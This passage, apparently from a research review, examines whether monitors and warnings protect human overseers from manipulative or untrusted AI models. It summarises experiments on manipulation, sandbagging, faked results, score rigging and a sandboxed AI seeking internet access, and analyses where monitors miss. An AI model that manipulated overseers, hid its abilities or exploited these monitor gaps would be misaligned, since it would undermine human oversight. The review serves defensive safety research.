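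The warnings probably looked more effective in this experiment than they would be in practice, because the chatbot had instructions to back off when a participant resisted and to drop any tactic after three uses. Warned participants had more reason to resist, so they may have faced a gentler chatbot than unwarned participants. A more persistent adversary might have recovered some of the influence it lost to the warnings.

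Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether tagging a reply as manipulative reduces its influence even when the reply is honest. Distrust may have spread to AI assistants in general. The warned group's agreement that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 over the session. In the other group it barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.54, although these participants had also learned by then that the chatbot had manipulated them.

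### From perfect labels to a working monitor

The DISARM result is good evidence that accurate warnings can greatly reduce a model's influence on what people believe, but it is not evidence that a monitor can produce such warnings, especially since the researchers' own attempt at a classifier failed. The warden experiment is smaller and its estimates are rougher, but it is more informative for anyone thinking of installing a monitor because it tested an ordinary model that had to work from the text alone, measured decisions, and included honest advisers.

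The figures don't support attributing the gap between the 78% reduction and the warden's 54% (from 65.4% to 30.4%) to imperfect detection. One is a change in average belief and the other is a change in how often people made a particular choice, and the chatbots and topics were different too. The warden also recommended what to do, whereas DISARM only described what the chatbot was doing. A warden with perfect detection might do better than either.

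The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues falls between the two, because it combined a real classifier with warnings that left the decision to the participant. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. At one point, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described the alternative in one plain sentence, although the favoured hotel had worse ratings and cost more. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each exchange. When it detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected pattern and offered a question to think about.

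Participants who could dismiss the dog's question followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, about a quarter less than the 71.7% in the group with no dog. When participants had to write an answer before continuing, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. The researchers had expected the written answer to give the best protection. With about 30 people in each group, they can't rule out that writing an answer helps, but there is no sign that it does. Briefing people on the five patterns beforehand, with or without a written exercise, had no significant effect.

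Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dismissable warnings didn't lead participants to flag more messages or to report more awareness of manipulation when asked afterwards. So people followed the chatbot less often without noticing more of its manipulation. A company that evaluates a monitor by asking its staff whether they spotted anything could therefore be misled, because staff may be better protected than their answers suggest, or may feel alert without being any better protected.

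### Warnings that people ignore

Warnings about a model's aims can work even when its messages contain nothing to flag. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side using facts and evidence, which a monitor looking for manipulative cues would miss. Some participants saw no label, some saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw that label with the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue and the order to hide its goal.

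Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with the AI label, but only 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The AI label probably had no effect because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. With an untrusted model, nobody has such instructions to quote. A company could attach a standing notice that the model may be trying to gain access, but the notice would be just as prominent on honest requests. The experiment didn't test this kind of notice, which would presumably make people discount true facts along with false ones.

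In two other experiments, people knew about the adviser's interest and followed its advice anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books. An advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

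The participants may not have been careless, since a reader who liked the sound of a sponsored book had little reason to refuse it. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. But when the researchers explained the set-up afterwards, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by 5 percentage points even in the group that had seen the labels, which suggests that some of them hadn't taken in the warning the first time.

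In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two providers of the same index fund, one of which was strictly worse. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other charged a lower management fee at the end. If a person invests x each period, pays a commission of β each time, and pays a share α of the final value as the management fee, they get back (x − β)(1 − α) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the index. The provider with the larger (x − β)(1 − α) is therefore better whatever the market does.

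This is simple once written down, but hard to see in a chat. Suppose one provider charges 2 per purchase and 10% at the end, and the other charges 4 and 5%. A person who invests 30 each period should choose the first, which leaves 28 × 0.90 = 25.2 per period instead of 26 × 0.95 = 24.7. A person who invests 50 should choose the second, which leaves 46 × 0.95 = 43.7 instead of 48 × 0.90 = 43.2.

A chatbot that promoted the worse provider reduced the share of people who chose the better one by 29.3 percentage points, compared with no advice. Presenting it as a bank's chatbot, and disclosing that the bank had a financial interest in the choice, made no detectable difference. The disclosure gave people a reason to be suspicious but didn't help them compare the fees, whereas the warden's note about Harbor and Anchor referred the participant to a calculation that settled the question.

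Most of these results fit the explanation that a warning works when the reader has an alternative to relying on the source. People who discount an argument about policy can keep their original opinion, and people who distrust a request for access can refuse it. But someone who must choose a fund and can't compare the fees may follow advice they don't trust because they have no other basis for choosing. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation. If it is right, warnings should help with overseeing permissions, where refusal is usually possible. They would help less with the particle accelerator in Christiano's example, because an overseer who can't follow the physics gains little from being told that it may be slanted. A monitor would help more there if it supplied a check that the overseer could carry out.

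### Conditions nobody has tested

Manipulation was common in all these experiments. Half of the conversations in the warden study were hostile, as was every conversation in the DISARM study. If manipulation is rare at work, most warnings there will be false, and a manager who learns this from experience might reasonably stop reading them. Participants in the warden study had no time to find out how often the warden was wrong.

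The participants also had no history with the adviser. A finance manager who has worked with a model for a year has seen it be right many times, and may trust it over a monitor that keeps interrupting. The model would also have information about the manager. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some of their adversaries the participant's personality scores and answers to a few questions about programming and investing. This made no significant difference, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse in hiring to 20 points better in the board pitch, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of personal knowledge. After a year of working with someone, a model would have far more information about them than these adversaries did.

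Repetition is also likely to weaken the warnings. People get used to computer security warnings and stop noticing them, though changing how the warnings look slows this down. Smith and colleagues expect that the effects they measured could fade in this way, as do Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", in which the presence of warnings reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative model. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning would have made them leave the conversation.

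Nobody has tested expert overseers either. The participants were members of the public deciding about jobs, funds and files that weren't their own. Experts may be better at telling sound warnings from unsound ones, and they usually have other evidence to rely on. But they might also be quicker to dismiss a monitor after it misreads an ordinary professional disagreement, as the warden did in hiring.

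The most serious gap in these studies is that none tested a model that knew a monitor was reading its messages. The warden never communicated with the adversary, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their chatbot from finding out which label people had seen. The closest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues, who told some of their chatbots to hide that they were promoting anything. These chatbots persuaded fewer people, 40.7% instead of 61.2%. A monitor that made an untrusted model this cautious would protect the overseer even without sending a warning. But customers also became worse at identifying the promoted books, with average accuracy falling from 17.9% to 9.5%. The chatbots were also hiding from customers, who are probably easier to fool than a monitor.

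A better test would run for weeks with people doing their own jobs, hide one hostile request among about a hundred honest ones, and tell the model about the monitor in half the cases. It would be expensive, because a hundred participants handling a hundred requests each would produce only about a hundred hostile cases. Wachowiak and colleagues collected more than twice that many in short online sessions.

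## Do people judge worse when a machine has already screened what they read?

A monitor changes the mix of messages that an overseer reads, and people judge differently when the mix changes. Suppose an untrusted model sends 10,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative, the same rate as in the test just proposed. The monitor catches 80% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 575 messages, of which 80 are manipulative, and passes 9,425, of which 20 are manipulative.

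Before screening, each message had a 1 in 100 chance of being manipulative. After screening, the chance is about 1 in 7 for a flagged message and 1 in 471 for an unflagged one. A finance manager who reads the flagged messages will mostly see honest ones. One who reads twenty unflagged messages a day will see a manipulative one about every five weeks.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and a standard model from psychology shows how steep the exchange is. Suppose the monitor gives every message a score, and the scores of honest and manipulative messages form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the monitor's sensitivity, written d′. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, then

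d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49.

Moving the threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, leaves d′ where it was. For the same 10,000 messages, the model gives these results:

| Manipulative messages caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Manipulation among passed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 100 | 99 | 36% | 1 in 224 |
| 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% | 1 in 471 |
| 95 of 100 | 1,980 | 4.6% | 1 in 1,585 |
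| 99 of 100 | 4,320 | 2.2% | 1 in 5,581 |

Going from 80 catches to 99 adds 3,825 false alarms. Real scores won't follow bell curves, and subtle manipulation probably scores much closer to honest advice than blatant manipulation does, so the last few catches may add even more false alarms than this.

### An audit with the same error rates

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) found similar rates when they tested AI auditors on logs of models working on benchmark tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had collected the logs, and human reviewers had already labelled a subset of them for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson reran METR's test with two of its original auditors and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and around 80% of the cases in which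 a model hid its abilities.

The test didn't measure manipulation, which will probably be harder for a monitor to detect. In one case that every auditor recognised, the model had written in its reasoning that it was rigging its own score. Most of the hidden-ability cases came from models that researchers had told to underperform, and a model that hides its abilities unprompted might look different.

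Hall and Thompson also found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sift through. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' news summary of the study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That means 40% of the flags were right, compared with 14% in the example above, probably because misbehaviour was more common. If the auditors were working at the 5% setting, this ratio implies that about 3% or 4% of the logs contained misbehaviour.

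Their conclusion is that the auditors they tested are not a feasible safeguard where catching nearly every case matters, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works like this. If a monitor catches a share s of the bad messages and flags a share a of the good ones, and it flags a share f overall, the share of bad messages is

π = (f − a) / (s − a).

In the example, (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives 1%. But if the monitor's true false alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 575 flags would imply that 2.3% of the messages were manipulative. When manipulation is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate causes a large relative error in the estimate. So the second half of the conclusion seems right for common misbehaviour, but much weaker for the rare kind that an overseer of an untrusted model worries about most.

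Organisations are using automated screening anyway because they have little choice. CAISI, the US government body that evaluates AI models, used AI reviewers to look for models cheating in its evaluations because reading every transcript by hand was not feasible.

### People miss what they seldom see

The 20 manipulative messages that get past the monitor reach an overseer who has just read hundreds of honest ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this situation in a 2005 *Nature* paper on rare items in visual search. According to a summary by the blogger Vivian Voss, observers looking at the same images missed about 7% of the targets when targets were common and at least 30% when they were rare, even if they had been told about the effect.

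Later experiments have reproduced the result many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets appeared in about half the trials and when they appeared in 30% or fewer, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rarer, people's sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, did not reliably change. But their criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", a very large shift, which means they wanted more evidence before reporting a target.

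The true shift may be smaller than reported. The least precise studies found the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards.

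Part of this is reasonable behaviour. A reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report manipulation only when the evidence favours it by more than (1 − π)/π to one, where π is the share of messages that are manipulative. This threshold is 99 to 1 when one message in a hundred is manipulative, and 470 to 1 after screening. A reader who follows this rule, has the same sensitivity as the monitor in the example and makes mistakes independently of it would catch 89% of manipulative messages if half of all messages were manipulative, 27% if one in a hundred were, and 11% after screening.

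The rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a miss is worse when a model is asking for control of the accounts. If it is a hundred times worse, the evidence needs to favour manipulation by only about 4.7 to 1, and the same reader would catch 73%. An overseer therefore needs to know how much harm a miss would do. That may not be enough, since people's criteria also seem to shift without their deciding to change them.

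Most of this research uses pictures. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is the closest experiment to reading messages, because it used an email task. According to the security company Kaspersky, 33 students took part, and 1%, 5% or 20% of their emails had malicious attachments. The rarer these emails were, the worse people were at spotting them. The paper's subtitle calls this a "prevalence paradox", because a better filter leaves fewer threats in the inbox and so may make people worse at recognising the ones that remain. The evidence is limited by the small sample, and spotting a dangerous attachment is a different task from noticing a slanted argument.

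The rarity of each type of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who regularly sees false deadlines and appeals to guilt might similarly stay alert to those but overlook a tactic that turns up once a year.

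### When nobody says who was right

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. A finance manager who approves a request hardly ever learns whether the message was honest, because usually nothing visibly goes wrong and nobody reports back. This difference between the laboratory and an office could change the direction of the effect.

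Some categorisation experiments without feedback have found the opposite effect, with people stretching a category as it becomes rarer to include items they would previously have left out. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "no" begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for. In visual search, leaving out feedback has generally weakened the usual effect without reversing it. Manipulation is more like the categories in the categorisation experiments than like a knife in a suitcase, since even careful readers disagree about where it begins. An overseer of well-screened messages might therefore start to see manipulation in ordinary advocacy. Nobody seems to have tested which way overseers drift, and it may depend on how much they hear about past mistakes.

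Explanations of the original effect differ too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter sessions should help, but if the main cause is that people demand more evidence before reporting a target, a rested reader will still let too much through.

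*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce misses, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only occasional bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. A company could copy this method by adding known manipulative messages to the manager's reading and revealing them afterwards, which would also test how well the manager catches them. Finding genuine misses by reading unflagged messages is very slow, because a reader would have to read about 471 messages, and judge every one correctly, to find one miss.

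All this reduces the benefit of a monitor but usually can't cancel it. With a blocking monitor like the one in the example, at most the 20 manipulative messages it misses can succeed, even if the overseer catches none of them. An overseer without a monitor would have to catch 80 of the original 100 to do as well, and Anthropic's testers caught less than 14% of dangerous commands. But a poor monitor can be worse than none. If it misses 70 of the 100, and the overseer's own miss rate rises from 50% to 75% because manipulation has become rarer, 52 or 53 messages succeed, compared with 50 without a monitor.

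### What silence seems to mean

An advisory monitor also influences how people read the messages it doesn't flag. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news headlines carry a warning, people rate the false headlines without one as more accurate, apparently because they assume someone has checked them.

Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* describes two online experiments with 6,739 US residents. Participants saw true and false headlines in Facebook's layout. Some participants saw warnings on some of the false headlines, while a control group saw no warnings. In the first experiment, false headlines without warnings gained almost a third as much credibility as those with warnings lost, according to the study notes in 1Cademy's *The implied truth effect*.

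That ratio gives a rough idea of when warnings do more good than harm. Suppose a warning reduces belief in a false item by W, the absence of a warning raises it by W/3, and t is the share of false items that get a warning. Warnings then reduce belief in false items overall when tW is greater than (1 − t)W/3, which means when t is above one quarter. If the ratio for headlines carried over to an AI model's messages, a monitor that catches 80% of false messages would be well above that threshold, but one that catches 20% would leave people slightly more credulous overall than no monitor.

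It might not carry over. On social media, a missing label can simply mean that nobody has looked at the story yet. A buffer's monitor reads everything, so its silence really is evidence, and readers are entitled to update on it. The odds that an unflagged message is manipulative are the original odds multiplied by

miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate).

In the example, this factor is 0.20/0.95, so when the monitor flags nothing, the odds of manipulation fall to about a fifth of what they were. But the 20% miss rate is an average over all kinds of manipulation. For a kind that the monitor misses 90% of the time, the factor is 0.90/0.95, and the odds barely change. An overseer who has often seen the monitor catch crude flattery has learned little about whether it would catch a misleading selection of facts.

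The DISARM experiment found some sign of the opposite effect, with warnings about one chatbot lowering people's trust in AI assistants generally. Both findings could be right, because a warning may damage the source's reputation while making its unflagged statements look safer.

Pennycook and colleagues fixed this for headlines by putting a "Verified" tag on the true stories, so that an untagged story no longer looked as if it had passed a check. A monitor could not accurately do the same, because it cannot verify most of what it passes. It could attach a narrower note, for example that it compared the requested permission with the task but did not check the claim about stalled corrections. The manager would then know where to look, though people may skim past a note that appears on 9,425 messages.

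### Leaning on the machine

When the monitor raises a flag, the overseer may follow it too readily, which researchers call automation bias. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found this bias in experts as well as novices. They described two kinds of error that result: overlooking a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it, and acting on the aid's bad advice.

With a monitor like the one in the example, where 86% of flags are false, a manager who obeyed every flag would reject 495 honest messages to stop 80 manipulative ones. The manager could also learn from experience to ignore flags. Voss reports that between 85% and 99% of alarms from hospital monitors are false or call for no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. Whether an overseer obeys flags or ignores them probably depends on how soon they discover that most are false.

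The newest evidence on over-reliance comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were close to an overseer's work, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid how confident the model was, to discourage people from simply deferring to it.

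People still deferred to the model. On questions that the model got wrong when working alone, panels of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On questions that the model got right, help raised the panels' accuracy by 7.3 points. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, and a company that tracked only the overall figure would have missed the problem. On unsafe plans, where an error matters most, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Listing alternative answers did little good. On a set of questions about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong but the correct one was also listed, only 11% of the people who chose a listed answer picked the correct one.

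Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier related study, found a milder version. People saw a model's two most likely answers to questions the model was unsure about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy did not change significantly.

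Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people only the parts on which the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on several tests of knowledge and reading, but did not improve it on the three tests of detecting deception. The researchers think this is because the model's smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, not whether someone in it was being deceptive. This is a bad sign for plans like Christiano's, which protect people from attacks by giving each of them only a small piece, because the signs of deception may be lost when the material is divided.

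### A verdict or the evidence

Overseers might rely on a monitor more sensibly if they saw less of its judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this on a simpler task, fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted passages, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, but people did better on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

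The researchers then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output helped people judge those 280 sentences. They used ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw either two opposing arguments or some combination of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores.

Showing people quoted evidence with the search results was the only form of help that clearly improved their overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's verdict, which people did not see, was correct, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations could be sound even when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them.

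Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised people's accuracy to 84–86% when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people. A bare verdict did no statistically detectable harm, so the harm seems to come from pairing a verdict with something persuasive. The interface warned people in several places that the material could be misleading, but they still over-relied on it. The pair of opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it.

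This affects how a monitor should word its warnings. The warden of Wachowiak and colleagues sent a risk level with two or three sentences of advice, which is close to the combination that misled people here. A monitor could instead tell the finance manager that the requested permission covers every billing record and that the corrections concern forty of them, with a link to the list. The manager can check that information, and it stays useful even if the monitor was wrong to flag the model.

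The result only partly carries over to monitoring untrusted models. Factual claims usually have evidence for or against them somewhere on the web, but an appeal to guilt has no source to quote. Whoever selects the evidence can also use that choice to mislead, which the fact-checker in this study had no reason to do. The evidence also stopped helping when raters from the same pool came back with more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Experienced overseers may therefore need a different kind of help from new ones, and a company would have to keep testing whether its monitor still helps.

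### Limiting how much reaches the reader

If people judge worse as they get more messages to review, showing them only the messages where their judgement adds something would help. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure, which raised total accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also had the evidence. On broader sets of tasks, the gain nearly disappears. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations and on average scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, human or AI. The models' confidence was a poor guide to where they were wrong.

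Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes to limit what reaches reviewers without judging its content at all. The argument starts from a simple condition. If V is the number of items that need review, L the time each one takes and C the reviewers' available time, proper review requires

V × L ≤ C.

When reviewers can't keep up with their load, they skip items or hurry. Naito cites research finding that when a promotion cuts the hours patent examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. AI makes this worse because it lets submissions grow at a compound rate, while hiring adds reviewers roughly linearly. If the load grows by a share g each year, doubling the reviewers offsets only ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years of growth, or 2.6 years at 30% growth. Lowering the growth rate gives much more time.

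Naito would therefore cap how much work an institution accepts for review. The cap applies to a score based on countable features such as pages, claims and references, because fifty short requests may take less time than one enormous one. Anyone can exceed the cap by accepting a burden, such as a wait. In simulations with assumed parameters, this delays overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review, and Naito presents it as a way to gain time.

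A page count is attractive for a buffer because persuasion can't change it. Counting claims would also restrict influence through facts, which a monitor looking for manipulative cues misses.

A cap is a poor replacement for a monitor, though. Suppose the manager has ten hours and needs five minutes for each message, enough for 120 of the 10,000. About one of those 120 will be manipulative if the company picks them at random, compared with about 17 if it picks them from the flagged messages. Even a monitor with many false alarms therefore helps the manager find roughly fourteen times as many manipulative messages in the same time.

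It makes more sense to cap the number of requests the model can submit, before the monitor reads any of them. Naito designed the scheme for places like patent offices, where anyone can submit and the institution can't control the volume. A company, by contrast, can limit its model to ten requests for new permissions a week. The limit would slow honest work, and a hostile model that needs only one approval could save its allowance for the request that matters. The person reading the requests would be fresher, but even the fresh readers in Anthropic's test of command approvals let most of the dangerous commands through.

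## Must the monitor be as capable as the model it watches?

A trusted monitor is usually weaker than the model it watches, and how much this matters depends on what the monitor has to notice. A model needs to understand the accounts and the manager to persuade a finance manager, but a monitor needs only the request and the task to notice that the model has asked for too much access. Pressure is also fairly easy to spot, since a monitor doesn't have to understand the accounts to see that a message repeats a request the manager refused an hour ago.

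Weaker models have done well at detecting deception for some time. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024), GPT-4 detected all of the misleading hints that other models had written, and the smaller Mixtral-8x7B detected 93%. Newer models aren't always better at it. *DECOR* (2026) tested one detection method with 15 models, and GPT-4o scored 0.935, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.915 but behind GPT-5.4 at 0.960.

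### A weak monitor in simulation

To compare wardens of different strengths, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced their human participants with language models. They ran 16,212 conversations in 14 scenarios, including the four from their human experiment. In one of the new scenarios, a sales representative pushes a nonprofit towards a premium plan when the basic one is enough. In another, an AI system confined to a sandbox asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access.

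The main comparison covered seven model families: Claude, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Within each family, the strongest model played the adversary and the weakest played the target, which makes the decision. The warden was a weak, middle or strong model from the same family.

| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the target) | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
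| Strong (same model as the adversary) | 10.8% |

The weak warden lowered the adversary's success by 21.2 points and the strong one by 23.9, so a warden less capable than the adversary achieved nearly nine tenths of the strong warden's reduction. The difference between the weak and strong wardens was statistically significant, but the middle warden's result did not differ significantly from either.

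The weak warden was the same model as the target. On its own, that model gave in to the adversary about a third of the time, but a second copy that only watched prevented most of those failures. Some of the protection may therefore come from having a reader that isn't also holding a conversation and reaching a decision. Telling the target to be sceptical also helped, giving competitive results without a warden, though several wardens did better.

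The wardens also reduced honest agents' success by 14.8 points, compared with 8.6 points in the human experiment. If a manipulated decision and a lost good recommendation are equally bad, these wardens do more good than harm only if more than about 40% of conversations are hostile, twice the share for human participants. The comparison between tiers measured only the adversary's success, so it doesn't show whether a stronger warden would raise fewer false alarms.

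In a separate test, some wardens could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. The adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its warning. Those fuller messages also had to include one concrete action for the target to take, so the advantage may come from the explanation, the instruction or both.

Simulated targets are particularly likely to follow an instruction. On the four shared scenarios, the models were harder to manipulate overall than people, although the figures without a warden were fairly close in hiring, investment and the board pitch. The models differed more from people in how they responded to the warden. When talking to an adversary, they followed the warden's advice extremely closely, and the warden's effect was similar to its effect on people only in the investment scenario. Any single model was also a poor stand-in for a group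 of people, because it made nearly the same decision on every run.

Wachowiak and colleagues therefore recommend the simulation for comparing wardens, not for estimating how easily people are manipulated. Even the comparison between wardens may not fully carry over to people. If a target obeys every warning, the quality of the warning matters little as long as the warden gives one. A finance manager who weighs the reasons might benefit more from a strong warden's better explanation, so the gap between weak and strong wardens, which was small in the simulation, could be larger with people.

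### Claims a weak monitor cannot check

A weak monitor has much more trouble with messages that persuade through factual claims, as many do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. The statement it argued for was true in half of the cases. An older and weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, acted as judge and chose between the statements before and after questioning Opus. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it would have done better to ignore Opus's case, but a monitor can't ignore the message it is screening.

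The researchers also tested debates, in which two copies of Opus argued opposite sides, and the results depended on the judge. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. In the warden simulations, Gemma 3 4B offered one of the two best balances between stopping adversaries and leaving honest agents alone. The experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that a model can be good at warning people about pressure and still be easy to mislead about facts.

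Very small models may not object when a source contradicts what they learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test in which models were given passages that stated a false value. Some models answered with both that value and their own, and objected to the source. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters did this. A 7-billion-parameter model did it once, and a 14-billion-parameter model did it in a quarter of its records.

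A stronger model's mistakes are also harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned from it consistently.

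These mistakes were unintentional. A deceptive model could choose which mistakes to make, so the figures may overstate how well a monitor would perform on an untrusted model.

A better checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which fails when the problem is too hard for them. On hard mathematical problems, their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. When a strong model wrote the answers, GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters. Replacing a weak monitor with a somewhat better one may therefore help very little if neither can follow the model's work.

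### How oversight changes as the gap grows

The four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* offer a way to calculate what a widening gap does. The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings in each game, one as the overseer (E_G) and one as the adversary (E_H). The probability that the overseer wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then estimated how fast each rating rises with general ability. Suppose the adversary's rating rises by m points for each point of general ability. If the watched model improves by Δ points and the monitor stays the same, the monitor's odds of success shrink by a factor of

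10^(mΔ/400).

With m = 1, an improvement of 400 points divides the odds by ten. With m = 0.25, it divides them by about 1.8, and with m = 0 it makes no difference. The effect depends on how much general ability helps a model get past its overseer in the particular task.

The trend was fairly encouraging in the games closest to manipulation. General ability helped the overseer but did little for the adversary in debate and in a role-played story about an AI trying to win trust and escape. In Mafia, a party game in which one player lies about their role, it helped both sides, but the overseers more. It helped the adversary more only in a game about hidden flaws in computer code.

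The estimated success rates were still low. At a gap of 400 points, the estimate for debate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and the estimates for the other games were lower. These figures assume the best arrangement of overseers, which may be a chain in which each oversees a slightly stronger model, so a single weak monitor could not beat them and might do worse. The figures are also extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability.

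*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested larger differences in size by pairing judges and agents from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters each. The agents had sometimes faked a result instead of admitting that they couldn't complete a task. Ordinary judges correctly classified 78–85% of the smallest agents' records but only 62–71% of the largest agents', and the smaller judges did notably worse than the larger ones. The labels treated as correct came from a vote among three stronger models, so these figures measure agreement with those models, not with an independently established truth.

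Greater ability doesn't always make a deceptive model harder to catch. In *Did you lie?* (2026), lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the researchers had told the models to lie. But most of the detectors did much worse on models that had learned to deceive through training. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that traces of concealed knowledge became harder to detect in larger models. These findings are a concern for the warden simulations and the oversight games, because their adversaries acted on instructions. A model whose training had made it hostile might give a weak monitor less to notice.

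### Giving a weak monitor something to check

Sometimes the monitor lacks information, and greater ability can't replace it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical result to show how far this limits any monitor that reads a single record. The same argument applies to messages. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of an honest model's messages and P₁ that of a hostile model's. If the monitor passes the set of messages A and flags the rest, its balanced accuracy is

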